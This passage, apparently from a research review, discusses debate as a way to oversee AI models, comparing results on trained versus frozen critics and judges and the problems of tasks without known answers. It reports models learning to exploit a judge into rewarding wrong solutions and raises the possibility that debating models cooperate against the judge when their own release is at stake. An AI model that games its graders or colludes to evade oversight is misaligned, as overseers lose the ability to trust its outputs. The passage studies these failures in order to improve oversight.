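The first term is the chance that no draw beats this solution, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, the top-scoring solution has an 18 percent chance of being selected, compared with 2 percent for a single draw. The researchers could strengthen the critic separately by selecting the critiques that lowered the judge's score the most.

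The experiments covered 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual logic. Without a critic, stronger selection for high judge scores sometimes reduced accuracy because the judge gave high scores to wrong solutions. Adding an ordinary critic reduced this effect in programming and formal proof. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference in any of the three areas.

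A critic also adds text, so as a control the team gave the proposer an equal amount of extra reasoning. Debate still did better than this control on programming and logic, but the extra reasoning helped more with formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, debate did no better than RLAIF, so they consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. Both results could be right, because best-of-10 selection treats each problem separately and chooses among solutions the model would have written anyway, while reinforcement learning can discover a style that succeeds against the same critic on every problem. A model may eventually learn to fool a frozen critic and a frozen judge, which together are just a better fixed grader, but a critic in training can adapt.

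Neither result is conclusive. Kenton and colleagues give few details of their frozen-critic runs. Gould and colleagues say their method couldn't detect a small benefit from a stronger critic, and that a benefit might appear under heavier selection or on harder problems. A direct test would train the same generator twice for the same number of steps, once against a critic that keeps learning and once against a copy frozen at the start.

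Competition without criticism did worse than grading one solution at a time in the Google DeepMind experiments, because Alice learned to exploit the judge faster when it compared two of Alice's solutions side by side. This is evidence against the idea that a judge who can't grade outputs reliably will be safer comparing them. The evidence favours giving the judge a critic, but so far only a few preliminary runs support making that critic a rival.

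### Tasks without known answers

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether debate was working. But debate is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers, and there are several reasons to doubt that the results will carry over.

If Alice and Bob disagree about a calculation in a mathematics problem, the judge can resist persuasion by redoing it. The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment could solve two-thirds of the problems alone. But if they disagree about whether a research plan is promising, the judge may have no calculation to redo. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge would then find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only seems plausible.

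Known answers also helped the researchers design the debates, even though the models never trained on those answers. Kenton and colleagues could see that accuracy collapsed without a word limit. On a task without known answers, they might have noticed from the critic's win rate that something was wrong, but they couldn't have checked whether their solution worked. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, but this test also requires knowing the correct answers.

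Some open-ended tasks may suit debate better than mathematics does. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to decide only whether Alice's final answer was right, so a judge who spotted a flaw in the reasoning might still have to solve the problem, because flawed reasoning can lead to a correct answer. A critic of a scientific proposal may only need to point out a hidden assumption or a missing control group, which a judge can recognize without being able to design a better study. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate could bring out such objections, but they haven't tested this.

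Models might also stop opposing each other on the tasks that matter most for safety. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect both sides to keep trying to win when training starts from models that aren't already working together against the judge. A model has little reason to cooperate with its opponent on a mathematics problem, but it might have a reason to when the question is whether the model itself is safe to release.

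For open-ended tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with a small judge and treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, not used in training, as ground truth. This would make the experiments possible, but the more powerful judge could share the training judge's mistakes, as larger models did in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges.
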